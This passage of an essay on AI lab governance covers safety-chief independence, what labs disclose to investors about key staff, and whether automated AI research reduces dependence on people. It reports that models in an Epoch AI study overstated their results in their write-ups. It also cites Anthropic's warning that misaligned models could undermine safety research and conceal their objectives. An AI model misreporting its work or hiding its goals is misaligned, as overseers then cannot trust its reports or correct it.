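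If a safety leader resigns in protest, managers can appoint a successor who agrees with them, and the post can lose its independence. The Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles partly address this problem in banking. They say that a bank's board should approve the appointment and dismissal of its chief risk officer, and that the bank should publicly disclose a removal. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could approve changes of safety chief in the same way. Managers would lose some freedom to reorganise and would find it harder to remove a safety chief who was bad at the job.

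### What labs tell investors

In its 2026 share prospectus, SpaceX, which owns xAI, called Elon Musk the "driving force" behind its growth and warned that losing him could significantly disrupt its management. It has no key-person insurance on him, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Such a policy pays a company if a named person dies or, in some cases, becomes disabled. It would not normally pay if Musk chose to leave, and SpaceX could raise money more easily than replace him.

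The prospectus was less informative about people who had already left. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had not mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC also asked whether SpaceX had considered writing down the value of xAI, which the February deal had put at $250 billion. SpaceX had warned only in general terms about "changes in personnel". SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, but its point is reasonable, because investors learn more from the number of founders who have left than from a warning that people might leave.

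Anthropic's filing devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) counts Dario Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. Mowshowitz titled a section of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing a slogan that OpenAI's staff posted in November 2023. Anthropic also disclosed that its founders will lose their voting majority if too many of them leave.

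The most informative figures would be how many people can lead a frontier training run and how many of them left in the past year. Publishing their names would give competitors a recruiting list, but a lab could safely give the numbers to its directors, who need them more than investors do.

### Whether AI researchers reduce the dependence on people

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, and Anthropic says in its filing that its models increasingly do other work too, including safety research. Mowshowitz interprets the company's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and believes the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. If the plan succeeded completely, a lab would need few human researchers. Two studies from 2026 suggest that people still supply much of the judgment.

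In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

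Choosing what to work on is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about once in 25 attempts. In a rerun by Sarah Wang (November 2026), newer models showed no clear improvement, with two scoring near chance and one below it. The human score shows that experts often disagree too, and a model that agrees with them could still be wrong about which project would succeed.

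Each study covers a narrow task, and models improve within months. But for now, the results fit a lab in which AI does most of the engineering while people choose the experiments and check the conclusions. Each of those people may matter more than before. Suppose 50 researchers direct 1,000 experiments a year, and automation then lets 20 researchers direct 10,000. Losing one researcher would then leave 500 experiments (5 per cent) without a director, up from 20 (2 per cent).

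Checking models' research also becomes more important. Anthropic warned that misaligned models could undermine the research they do for the company, and that its models have become better at concealing their objectives. Anyone who can reliably spot this would be very hard to replace. A lab that hires fewer junior researchers because models do their work will also train fewer potential successors.

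Automation could change who has power over a lab's leaders. If models could keep a project running for months after a walkout, several hundred engineers would lose much of their leverage. The few people directing the models would gain leverage, and they would find it easier to act together, because twenty people can agree in an afternoon to leave without a public job offer to convince each of them that the others will go.
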